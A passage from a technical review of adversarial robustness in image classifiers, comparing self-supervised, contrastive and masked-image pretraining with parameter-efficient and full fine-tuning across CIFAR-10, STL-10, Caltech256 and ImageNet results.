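The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the pretrained networks' advantage over the scratch network. Chen and colleagues picked checkpoints by clean accuracy, and the one they picked for the scratch run came from epoch 99. By then the scratch network had trained for almost 70 epochs past the first drop in the learning rate, after which robust overfitting usually sets in. The pretrained networks had trained for only 15 to 30 epochs past it, so they had much less time to overfit. This hardly affects the comparison between standard and robust backbones, because their checkpoints come from similar epochs.

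The other reason is that someone else trained a better ResNet-50. RobustBench lists one from the Robustness software library, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with no extra data. When Croce and Hein attacked it with APGD on the cross-entropy loss, usually a stronger test than PGD, its robust accuracy was 51.72%. That is 4.5 points above the scratch baseline of Chen and colleagues and slightly above every pretrained network in their table. Its clean accuracy, 87.0%, is also higher.

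The two ResNet-50s surely differ in details of training, and nobody has reported how much self-supervised pretraining would add to the better recipe. It might still help, but the three points in the table probably overstate how much these pretraining tasks improve on a well-tuned run from scratch, much as the original figure for ImageNet pretraining did.

### Standard fine-tuning and frozen backbones

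The remaining rows of the grid show how much robustness carries over when target training is standard, or when it leaves the backbone alone. All the results below are for robust backbones:

| Target training | Selfie clean / robust | Rotation clean / robust | Jigsaw clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all weights | 94.69% / 0.00% | 94.79% / 0.00% | 93.06% / 0.00% |
| Standard, inherited blocks frozen | 78.93% / 6.30% | 86.83% / 18.22% | 80.47% / 2.68% |
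| Adversarial, inherited blocks frozen | 74.30% / 37.65% | 82.32% / 45.10% | 72.76% / 32.59% |

Full fine-tuning on unperturbed images removed all measurable robustness from the robust backbones. Their clean accuracy was also 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than that of standard backbones fine-tuned the same way. Robust pretraining therefore had no benefit against this attack for developers who plan to fine-tune the whole network on unperturbed images.

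*AEMIM* (2024) reports a similar outcome on ImageNet. It adversarially pretrained transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, to reconstruct hidden patches, then fine-tuned them on unperturbed images. Accuracy still fell towards zero as the budget grew. Adversarial pretraining helped slightly at a budget of about half a brightness level out of 255, roughly a sixteenth of the budget in the CIFAR-10 experiments. There, the adversarially pretrained network kept 16.0% accuracy, compared with 11.9% for a network with twice as many epochs of standard pretraining.

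Freezing the pretrained blocks preserved some robustness even when the remaining layers received standard training, though only Rotation pretraining kept more than a few percent. Training the remaining layers adversarially instead raised robustness by 27 to 31 points. This brought the Rotation network within about two points of the network trained adversarially from scratch, although its first three blocks had learned only to recognize rotation angles.

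The grid omits the corresponding runs with a frozen standard backbone, which would show how much of that 45.10% depends on adversarial pretraining. The closest substitute is an experiment with randomized smoothing, a defense based on random noise. In its usual form, the network trains on images with Gaussian noise added and classifies a new image by a vote over many noisy copies. Chen and colleagues used it in place of adversarial training during pretraining only, then ran adversarial fine-tuning as before:

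| Pretraining | Target training | Selfie robust | Rotation robust | Jigsaw robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial, inherited blocks frozen | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Randomized smoothing | Adversarial, inherited blocks frozen | 30.57% | 34.23% | 33.84% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all weights | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Randomized smoothing | Adversarial, all weights | 50.23% | 51.25% | 50.94% |

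With the inherited blocks frozen, adversarial pretraining scored 7 points higher than pretraining with noise for Selfie and 11 points higher for Rotation, but slightly lower for Jigsaw. The advantage disappeared when every weight could change. The noise-trained backbones then averaged 50.8%, the same as the standard ones. The noise-trained Jigsaw result may be a copying error, because it matches the standard Jigsaw result exactly in clean accuracy, robust accuracy and epochs. Such an error would not matter much, since the other two noise-trained results average 50.7%.

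### More images for pretraining

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a larger unlabeled dataset would improve a robust backbone. They drew 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, pretrained adversarially on each set, and fine-tuned adversarially on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning updated every weight, robust accuracy was 49.64%, 49.66% and 50.61%, respectively.

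They describe this as steady growth and suggest that more unlabeled images could continue to improve the results almost for free. But five times as many images raised robust accuracy by only 0.97 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in a difference between two such measurements. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 85.29% to 85.18%. With the inherited blocks frozen, robust accuracy rose only from 30.00% to 30.24%. Even with the largest set, the results were no better than those of the standard backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself.

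Carmon and colleagues gained much more, about seven points, when they added 500,000 images from the same collection to adversarial training on the target task. The two experiments differ in number of images, architecture and loss, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Self-supervision during target training

A task such as Rotation can also be used outside pretraining. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction as a second loss during adversarial training on the target task, so the network learns both the class and the angle in a single stage.

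Chen and colleagues compared this single-stage method, which uses a combined loss, with adversarial fine-tuning of their robust Rotation backbone. The two-stage network had 1.97 points more clean accuracy but 0.74 points less robust accuracy under PGD, the attack used to train both networks. It did better on all 12 kinds of attack not used in training, by 1.03 to 6.53 points. Separate pretraining also lets one backbone serve many target tasks, while the combined loss needs a full training run for each.

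Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, studied self-supervision both as pretraining and as part of adversarial training. They agree that it can improve robustness but caution that the benefit depends on the details.

### Combining the three tasks

The networks fine-tuned from the Selfie, Rotation and Jigsaw backbones have similar robust accuracy but make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues built perturbations against the Selfie network and tested them on the other two. The Rotation network misclassified 38.9% of the perturbed images and the Jigsaw network 39.0%. Both misclassified about 15% of the unperturbed images, so the perturbations caused about 24 points of the error. At least 14% of the successful perturbations fooled only one of the two networks. This suggested that the pretraining tasks might complement one another,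 and Chen and colleagues combined them in two ways.

The first was to pretrain one shared backbone on all three tasks, with a separate small network for each. Every task has its own perturbation $\delta^{(i)}$, and the attack maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell_p^{(i)}\big(x+\delta^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \log\det\big(G^\top G\big)$$

The columns of $G$ are the gradients of the three losses with respect to their perturbations, each scaled to length 1. For two tasks whose gradients meet at an angle $\varphi$, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\varphi = \sin^2\varphi$. Its logarithm is 0 when the gradients are at right angles, about −1.4 at 30 degrees, and falls without limit as they line up. The last term therefore favors perturbations that attack the backbone from different directions, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

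After adversarial fine-tuning of every weight, the results were:

| Robust backbone | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie alone | 86.02% | 51.05% | 50 |
| Three tasks, λ = 0 | 84.44% | 49.53% | 47 |
| Three tasks with the diversity term | 83.00% | 52.22% | 56 |

Simply adding the tasks together did worse than Selfie alone. With the diversity term, joint pretraining did better than Selfie alone and beat the best standard backbone by 1.3 points of robust accuracy. But its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower than that backbone's, so the gain may partly have come at the expense of clean accuracy. The paper's tables also include no standard backbone pretrained on all three tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the adversarial examples.

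The second method leaves pretraining unchanged and averages the predictions of the three networks after adversarial fine-tuning. Pairs of networks reached 53.1% to 53.8% robust accuracy, and all three together reached 54.64%, with 86.04% clean accuracy. The three-network average has the highest robust accuracy in the paper, 3.59 points above the best network pretrained on a single task and 2.42 points above the jointly pretrained one, but it requires training three networks and running all of them on every image. The result provides little evidence about robust pretraining in particular, because averaging several networks often helps and Chen and colleagues do not report the same average for networks that started from standard backbones or random weights.

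### Later tests under AutoAttack

All of these figures come from 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack published the same year, RobustBench lists the average of three networks at 51.56%, down from 54.64%. A drop of three points is normal for sound adversarial training, so there is no sign that the defense merely made PGD less effective.

The corrected figure is still modest for three networks. The single ResNet-50 from the Robustness library scores 49.25% on the same test. Two wider single networks trained without extra images beat the average of three. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues scores 53.42%, and TRADES scores 53.08%. RobustBench does not list the individual networks from the grid, so the only evidence for the near-tie between standard and robust starts comes from PGD. Testing with AutoAttack could easily reorder results half a point apart.

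Fan and colleagues tested the joint pretraining method with AutoAttack on a smaller ResNet-18. They compared it with a backbone that had already gone through supervised adversarial training on the same dataset:

| Robust pretraining | Target training | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint self-supervised | Adversarial, all weights | 48.13% | 22.53% |
| Supervised | Adversarial, all weights | 46.19% | 21.61% |
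| Joint self-supervised | Standard, linear head only | 16.07% | 4.17% |
| Supervised | Standard, linear head only | 42.22% | 19.53% |

With full adversarial fine-tuning, the self-supervised backbone beat the supervised one by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. With a frozen backbone it was far behind, but there the supervised backbone had an obvious advantage because it had already been trained to separate the same classes under attack. These results confirm that a label-free robust backbone can be a good starting point under a strict test. However, both rows for each method start from robust pretraining, so they do not show whether a standard self-supervised backbone would have done as well.

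Xu and colleagues made that comparison with transformers instead of ResNets. They pretrained by reconstructing hidden patches, with and without adversarial perturbations, then fine-tuned both versions adversarially on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. They report that the adversarially pretrained version was consistently better, which conflicts with the near-tie in the 2020 grid. However, their method also penalizes mutual information between the perturbed image and its features during pretraining (roughly, how much the features reveal about the exact input), so the advantage reflects the combined effect of the perturbations and the penalty. Transformers may also behave differently from convolutional networks here, since they usually need more training images to perform comparably.

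## Adversarial contrastive pretraining

Rotation and Jigsaw pretraining train a network to identify how an image was altered, whereas contrastive learning trains it to produce nearly the same features despite the alteration. This is closer to what a robust classifier needs, since an attack succeeds by making a tiny change in the image cause a large change in the features. Adversarial contrastive pretraining adds adversarial perturbations to the alterations that the features should withstand.

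### The contrastive loss

SimCLR, a standard contrastive method from 2020, makes two altered copies, called views, of every unlabeled image in a batch by randomly cropping, flipping and recoloring it. The backbone turns each view into features, and a small temporary network, the projector, maps the features to a shorter vector $z$. For a given view, the other view of the same image is the positive and all views of other images are negatives. In a batch of 512 images, each view has 1,022 negatives.

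The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

$$\ell_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)+\sum_m \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_m^-)/\tau\big)}$$

where $z^+$ is the positive's vector, $z_m^-$ are the negatives' vectors, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the network picks the right partner for a view out of all the candidates. Lowering the loss pulls the two views of an image together and pushes other images away. Without the negatives, the network could score perfectly by giving every image the same features.

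Standard contrastive learning yields good features with almost no resistance to adversarial attack. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, froze it and added a linear head. Clean accuracy was 91.25%, but robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 0.63%.

### One adversarial training step

The adversarial version of InfoNCE lets an attacker perturb the views before the network compares them:

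$$\ell_{\text{AdvNCE}} = \max_{\delta,\,\delta^+,\,\{\delta_m^-\}} \ell_{\text{NCE}}\big(x+\delta,\; x^+ +\delta^+,\; \{x_m^- +\delta_m^-\}\big)$$

with every perturbation inside the budget. Take an invented case with $\tau = 0.5$ and only two negatives. A view of a truck has similarity 0.8 to its positive, and 0.1 and −0.2 to the negatives. The network then gives the positive a probability of 0.72, for a loss of 0.32.

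PGD then perturbs the views to raise this loss. Suppose that after five steps the similarity to the positive has dropped to 0.2, while the similarities to the negatives are 0.6 and 0.0. The probability of the positive is now 0.26 and the loss is 1.36, because the truck view is more similar to a different photograph than to its own positive. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed views. After about 1,000 epochs, it discards the projector and keeps the backbone for fine-tuning.

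### What the main methods change

Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), by Kim and colleagues, perturbs only one of the two views. It uses the perturbed copy as an additional positive alongside the clean second view, so the network has to bring together the representations of the first view, its perturbed copy, and the second view.

In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried three arrangements of clean and perturbed views under the name ACL. The best one adds the ordinary loss on two clean views to the adversarial loss on perturbed copies of them. Batch normalization layers rescale the values inside a network according to their mean and spread, which differ between clean and perturbed images. ACL therefore keeps a separate set of normalization parameters for each kind of image and shares all other weights. Fine-tuning uses the set for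 perturbed images by default.

After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, the best arrangement with a single shared set reached only 40.10% robust accuracy, compared with 52.82% with two sets and 49.36% from random weights. A badly built robust backbone can therefore be a worse starting point than random weights.

AdvCL, from Fan and colleagues, perturbs the original image instead of a cropped or recolored view, since attackers at test time also work on full images. It adds a view that contains only the image's fine detail (the high frequencies in its Fourier transform). AdvCL also groups the training images into clusters with another pretrained network and uses the clusters as stand-in labels for a second adversarial loss, so that the features separate classes as well as individual images. In tests with a linear head on a frozen backbone, attacking the original image brought most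 of the improvement. The stand-in labels added about 1.6 points and the high-frequency view added 0.3.

Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, traced much of the remaining weakness to the random alterations themselves. Contrastive learning needs strong ones, with crops as small as a tenth of the image, or the features become poor. But robustness learned on such crops transfers badly to whole test images, and crops from two different classes can both come out as plain white squares. Their method, DynACL, therefore begins at full strength and weakens the alterations every 50 epochs until little more than flipping is left:

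$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \Big\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

Here $s$ is the strength at epoch $t$, $K$ is 50 and $T$ is the total number of epochs. The weight of the adversarial loss rises on the same schedule. A variant, DynACL++, finishes with a short round of adversarial training on cluster labels from the network itself.

All four methods train a robust backbone from random weights. DeACL, which *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduced to save computation, converts a finished standard backbone instead. As *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) formulates it, a copy $f_R$ of the standard backbone $f$ learns to minimize

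$$d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}), f_R(x)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two feature vectors are and $\gamma$ is 2. The first term preserves the standard features and the second keeps them steady under attack, all without labels. A developer who has only a standard checkpoint can thus still begin target training from a robust one.

### Results after adversarial full fine-tuning

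Jiang and colleagues included both relevant baselines, random weights and standard SimCLR. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned all weights with TRADES for 25 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They tested robustness with PGD and chose checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Start | Views in pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
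|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR | Two clean | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL | Two perturbed | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL | One perturbed, one clean | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL | Two perturbed, two clean | 82.19% | 52.82% |

The full version of ACL gains 3.46 points over training from scratch. Standard pretraining with SimCLR gains only 0.61, which leaves ACL 2.85 points ahead of a standard backbone. In Chen and colleagues' grid, by contrast, standard pretraining supplied nearly all of the benefit.

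Adversarial examples alone do not explain the difference, because perturbing both views and dropping the clean ones barely improved on SimCLR and lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. A robust Selfie backbone, fine-tuned the same way, reached 49.83%, slightly less than standard SimCLR. The best version of ACL also processes four views of each image, while SimCLR processes two, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. The table has one run per row, but 2.85 points is several times the sampling error on 10,000 test images.

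The gain over training from scratch is less certain. Rice and colleagues had already reached 53.1% under PGD with an early-stopped ResNet-18 that started from random weights, which is as good as the best ACL result. The gain was also smaller on a larger network, a Wide ResNet 34-10, where ACL raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.72%. ACL's clearest advantage was faster fine-tuning. After one epoch, the ACL network had 47.38% robust accuracy on held-out images, while training from random weights took about 75 epochs to reach that level. This comparison excludes ACL's 1,000 epochs of pretraining.

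For RoCL, Kim and colleagues write that fine-tuned networks are more robust than networks trained from scratch. Their own table supports this in only one of four direct comparisons:

| Architecture | Target training | From scratch | From RoCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 44.50% | 40.77% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.01% | 43.85% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain adversarial training | 46.76% | 50.60% |
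| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 53.49% | 45.68% |

Adding the contrastive loss to plain adversarial fine-tuning raised the two RoCL networks to 49.66% and 52.44%, but no network was trained from scratch with the same combined loss for comparison. The fine-tuning recipe probably caused the low figures from plain fine-tuning. The ResNet-18 did better, at 47.69%, when its backbone stayed frozen and only the head was trained adversarially. Fan and colleagues later fine-tuned a RoCL ResNet-18 adversarially and measured 51.35% under the same kind of attack, more than ten points above the original result.

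Later papers tested with AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 after adversarial training of all weights, again at 8/255:

| Robust start | Fan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.19% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 47.88% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 49.27% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, clusters from an ImageNet network | 49.77% | 49.97% |
| AdvCL, clusters without ImageNet | Not tested | 48.58% |
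| DynACL | Not tested | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | Not tested | 50.31% |

Neither table has a row for random weights or for SimCLR. The closest row to a scratch baseline is the top one, a network that was fine-tuned after supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues list supervised adversarial training alone at 46.23%. DynACL beats that by 4.3 points, but the second round of training accounts for 2.7 of them.

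*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) repeated the fine-tuning three times from the published backbones and obtained 49.42% with ACL and 50.52% with DynACL, with standard deviations below 0.1 points. Differences of about a point between these methods are therefore reproducible, at least for a given backbone. It is still unknown whether ACL keeps its lead over SimCLR under AutoAttack.

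### Why frozen backbones show larger gaps

Contrastive papers often give linear probing more prominence than adversarial full fine-tuning. With a standard linear head on the frozen backbone, Luo and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 26.12% for RoCL, 37.62% for ACL and 45.04% for DynACL. The gap between RoCL and DynACL is 18.9 points with linear probing and 5.5 points after adversarial full fine-tuning.

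Training only the head cannot correct features that change greatly under a small perturbation. When all weights can change, adversarial training with real labels corrects these features, and the weakest backbones benefit most because they have the most to correct. RoCL gained 18.9 points from full fine-tuning, while DynACL gained 5.5. During fine-tuning, the networks also share an architecture, training images and a loss, which limit them all in the same way. Fan and colleagues similarly point out that updating every weight reduces the advantage of robust pretraining.

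Jiang and colleagues froze the ACL backbone and trained a linear head adversarially with each of its two sets of normalization parameters. Robust accuracy was 44.22% with the parameters for perturbed images and 0.28% with those for clean images, though the convolutional weights were identical. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, the two versions reached 52.82% and 52.36%. Linear probes are therefore a poor guide to which backbone is the better starting point for adversarial fine-tuning.

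Weak attacks also inflate measured robustness more for linear probes than for fully fine-tuned models. With a frozen RoCL backbone, Fan and colleagues measured 39.54% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 28.38% under AutoAttack, a drop of 11.16 points. After full fine-tuning of the same backbone, the drop was only 3.5 points.

### Few labels

Fine-tuning can correct a weak backbone only if the target task supplies enough information, so a good starting point should matter more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding most of the CIFAR-10 labels. They pretrained a network on all 50,000 images without labels, then trained it normally on the labeled images and used it to guess the remaining labels. Finally, they returned to the pretrained weights and trained adversarially on all the images, using both the true and the guessed labels.

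| Share of labels | Start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No pretraining | 70.79% | 50.43% |
| 10% | Robust Selfie | 72.16% | 50.37% |
| 10% | ACL | 76.66% | 51.09% |
| 1% | No pretraining | 41.88% | 30.46% |
| 1% | Robust Selfie | 53.54% | 37.75% |
| 1% | ACL | 75.66% | 50.67% |

ACL adds less than a point of robust accuracy with 10% of the labels, but twenty points with 1%, or 50 labels per class. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack. With 1% of the labels, ACL reached 45.65% and DynACL++ reached 46.95%. The DynACL++ result is slightly higher than supervised adversarial training achieved in their experiments with every label.

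Most of the twenty points seem to come from more accurate guessed labels. With 1% of the labels, the guesses were correct for 86.73% of the training images with ACL, 46.75% with Selfie and 37.67% without pretraining. But the guessing stage uses ordinary training on clean images, and standard contrastive backbones also do well at that. A linear head on a frozen ACL backbone with clean normalization reached 91.02% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 91.25% that Kim and colleagues measured for SimCLR. SimCLR might therefore have guessed the labels just as well, but the experiment did not test it. Jiang and colleagues themselves credit the result to the label efficiency of contrastive learning.

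STL-10, which has ten classes, 5,000 labeled training images and 100,000 unlabeled ones, is a more natural example of scarce labels. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, supervised adversarial training reached 29.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the repeated runs from 2023, adversarial full fine-tuning reached 43.21% starting from ACL and 45.64% starting from DynACL. Freezing the DynACL backbone and adversarially training only the head reached 47.69%, so retraining every weight on so few labels lost some of the benefit of pretraining.

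### Pretraining on a different dataset

In most of these experiments, the backbone was pretrained on the target images, but a developer with a new task usually has to use one pretrained on other images. The 2023 paper also tested this case, using AutoAttack to measure robustness after adversarial full fine-tuning. The last column gives Luo and colleagues' result for supervised adversarial training alone, which used a different recipe.

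| Target | Pretraining images | ACL | DynACL | Supervised alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 49.42% | 50.52% | 46.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.07% | 47.40% | 46.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 24.16% | 24.70% | 23.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 22.67% | 24.17% | 23.27% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 43.21% | 45.64% | 29.21% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 32.66% | 35.25% | 29.21% |

Backbones pretrained on a different dataset lose much of their advantage over supervised training. On the two CIFAR datasets, DynACL stays about a point ahead and ACL falls behind. On STL-10, these backbones still help, but by three to six points instead of fourteen to sixteen. The source datasets here are small, so a backbone pretrained on a large and varied collection might transfer better.

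### Masked images on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues provide a comparison on a larger dataset, with hidden-patch reconstruction in place of contrastive learning. They adversarially trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs from several starts, using one-step PGD, and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 66.02% | 31.40% |
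| Standard backbone, supervised | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| Standard backbone, hidden patches | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| Robust backbone, hidden patches (MIMIR) | 71.02% | 37.22% |

MIMIR gains 5.8 points over training from scratch, while standard pretraining on the same task gains 4.2. MIMIR's margin over the standard backbone is therefore 1.6 points, or 3.5 if the standard backbone is the supervised one. As before, MIMIR's penalty on mutual information contributes to this margin. Adversarial pretraining without the penalty ended at 19.32%, because one-step fine-tuning produced a network that resisted only one-step attacks. With two-step fine-tuning it reached 36.90%, compared with 38.16% for MIMIR, also with two steps.

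The margin also depends on the architecture. With 300 epochs of fine-tuning on two-step attacks, MIMIR reached 46.10% on the small transformer, while an earlier recipe that starts from standard pretrained weights reached 44.04%. When convolutional layers replaced the transformer's first layer, MIMIR reached 48.44% and the earlier recipe 48.08%. On ConvNeXt-T, a purely convolutional network, the results were 48.76% and 48.60%, respectively. The last two differences are smaller than the sampling error on the 5,000 test images.

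## How the number of trained weights changes the comparison

In the contrastive experiments, the choice of backbone mattered much more when training updated only the head than when it updated every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls between the two in the number of weights it trains. It is popular for large backbones because a developer can reuse one frozen backbone and store only a small file of trained weights for each task. Hua and colleagues tested these methods on robust and standard backbones, using transformers pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs.

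### Six ways to train the network

The two architectures were ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million weights, and Swin-B, a transformer of similar size that relates patches mainly within small windows. Hua and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four parameter-efficient methods. The weight counts below follow from their settings and the usual dimensions of ViT-B, and leave out the head:

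- **Adapters** are small two-layer networks inserted into every layer of the transformer, with about 1.8 million weights in total.
- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix, for a total of about 0.6 million trained weights.
- **Bias tuning** trains only the constants that the layers add to their outputs, about 0.1 million weights.
- **Prompt tuning** adds ten trainable vectors to the sequence of patch vectors at every layer, about 0.09 million weights.

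The robust backbones were adversarially trained on ImageNet with three PGD steps at 4/255. Adversarial training on the target task used seven steps at 8/255, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Caltech256 is the harder test because Hua and colleagues trained on only 57 images per category, compared with thousands in CIFAR-10.

### Results from each start

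Each cell gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, first from the standard backbone and then from the robust one:

| Method | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Caltech256 | Swin-B, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.45% / 51.62% | 51.79% / 59.12% | 25.91% / 36.68% | 34.77% / 49.13% |
| Adapters | 29.13% / 52.63% | 32.83% / 55.70% | 10.94% / 46.51% | 10.27% / 52.73% |
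| LoRA | 47.68% / 56.28% | 47.67% / 56.88% | 1.07% / 45.16% | 0.28% / 50.25% |
| Bias tuning | 31.19% / 52.94% | 35.02% / 56.94% | 16.07% / 47.19% | 1.44% / 52.43% |
| Prompt tuning | 31.40% / 54.25% | 35.12% / 57.38% | 9.89% / 46.79% | 18.36% / 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 0.21% / 35.81% | 1.62% / 37.30% | 0.50% / 48.22% | 0.60% / 54.47% |

The robust backbone has higher robust and clean accuracy in all 24 comparisons, but its lead in robust accuracy ranges from 1.2 to 53.9 points. With full fine-tuning of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the two backbones are almost level, much as in the self-supervised grid of Chen and colleagues. With linear probing, the standard backbones have almost no robustness on either dataset.

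With a standard backbone, full fine-tuning is the best method in every column. LoRA comes within about four points of it on CIFAR-10, but no parameter-efficient method reaches 20% on Caltech256.

A developer can usually choose the training method as well as the backbone, so comparing each backbone's best result across methods is also useful. On CIFAR-10, the robust backbone's best result is higher than the standard backbone's by 5.8 points with ViT-B and 7.3 with Swin-B. On Caltech256, the differences are 22.3 and 19.7 points.

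Some of the lowest scores on Caltech256 come from networks that failed to learn the task. Starting from the standard backbones, LoRA reached a clean accuracy of 1.01% with ViT-B and 0.29% with Swin-B, while random guessing would score about 0.4%. Bias tuning of Swin-B scored 1.44% both with and without an attack, as would happen if the network gave the same answer for every image. Mądry and colleagues had seen small networks collapse in this way under adversarial training. These combinations of backbone, method and settings failed, so the runs don't show how robust a successfully trained LoRA network would have been.

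Hua and colleagues also asked whether a much larger pretraining dataset could replace robust pretraining. They tried a version of CLIP, a standard backbone, that was pretrained to match about two billion images with their captions. With ViT-B, CLIP was less robust than the standard ImageNet backbone in nine of twelve comparisons. Full fine-tuning from CLIP reached 45.26% on CIFAR-10 but only 5.29% on Caltech256. These results show that pretraining on more unperturbed images doesn't reliably replace adversarial pretraining, but they don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because CLIP also differs from the ImageNet backbone in its training task.

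### Why frozen weights favor a robust start

Frozen weights remain sensitive to small perturbations, so the trained weights have to compensate. The contrastive experiments showed that linear probing, which trains only the head, allows the least compensation. Adversarial training can make the head rely little on unstable features, but in a standard backbone most of the features that separate the classes are unstable, so ignoring them also removes the information needed for classification.

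Bias tuning reaches every layer but has an obvious limit. Suppose an attack changes the input of a linear layer from $u$ to $u+v$. The layer's output then changes by

$$\big(W(u+v)+b\big) - \big(Wu+b\big) = Wv,$$

which does not depend on the trained constants $b$. They can reduce the effect of the attack only indirectly, by changing how the nonlinear operations elsewhere in the network respond.

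LoRA does change the response itself, but only in some directions. It replaces $W$ with $W+BA$, where $A$ has as many rows as the chosen rank $r$. For any change $v$ with $Av=0$,

$$(W+BA)v = Wv,$$

so the layer responds exactly as it did before training. ViT-B represents each patch with 768 numbers, and Hua and colleagues used a rank of 16. In every matrix that LoRA modifies, the old response therefore survives in at least 752 of 768 dimensions. The limit is less severe for the network as a whole, because trained matrices in earlier layers also alter what reaches the later ones.

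Freezing layers becomes useful when the backbone is robust, because the frozen layers already dampen small perturbations and training cannot undo this. Hua and colleagues attribute the success of linear probing on Caltech256 mainly to robustness inherited from pretraining.

Their images of the loss gradient fit this account. With a robust backbone, the gradient with respect to the pixels visibly followed the content of the photograph. With a standard backbone, it followed the content more closely after full fine-tuning than after parameter-efficient training. This is a visual impression from a few examples, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

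### Which weights to train

With a standard backbone on CIFAR-10, LoRA gave much better results than adapters with about a third as many trained weights, so the number of trained weights cannot be the whole explanation.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested this more directly. They started from a ViT-B with standard ImageNet pretraining and adversarially trained about 5% of its existing weights on CIFAR-10. To choose them, they spent one epoch measuring how large the gradient of the adversarial loss was for each weight, then kept the weights with the largest average. They compared this with three other ways of choosing the same number of weights, under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

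| Trained weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| 5% with the largest values | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| 5% with the largest gradients on unperturbed images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| 5% with the largest gradients on adversarial images | 82.55% | 44.41% |
| All weights | 85.04% | 43.60% |

Training a well-chosen 5% of the weights matched full fine-tuning in robust accuracy, while training a random 5% was more than 30 points worse. Even training 1% gave 40.82% under AutoAttack, compared with 41.16% for full fine-tuning. Training a small set of weights can therefore correct much of a standard backbone's sensitivity, if they are the right weights. The gap between chosen and random weights may be somewhat exaggerated, because all the selections used the same training schedule. Weights with small gradients change less at a given learning rate and might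 have needed a higher one.

In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also got good results from a standard pretrained backbone. They extended LoRA to the patch-embedding layer and the head, and added a trainable normalization step before each LoRA module. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, this reached 46.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.26% for full fine-tuning, while training about 5% as many weights. Ordinary LoRA reached 45.13%. Training only the patch-embedding layer gave 15.13%, and training only the existing normalization parameters gave 20.97%.

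The two groups disagree about LoRA and FullLoRA on TinyImageNet, which is closer to Caltech256 in its number of classes. These are their AutoAttack results for ViT-B at 8/255:

| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Wang, Ding and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 22.07% | 14.92% |
| LoRA | 18.42% | 4.89% |
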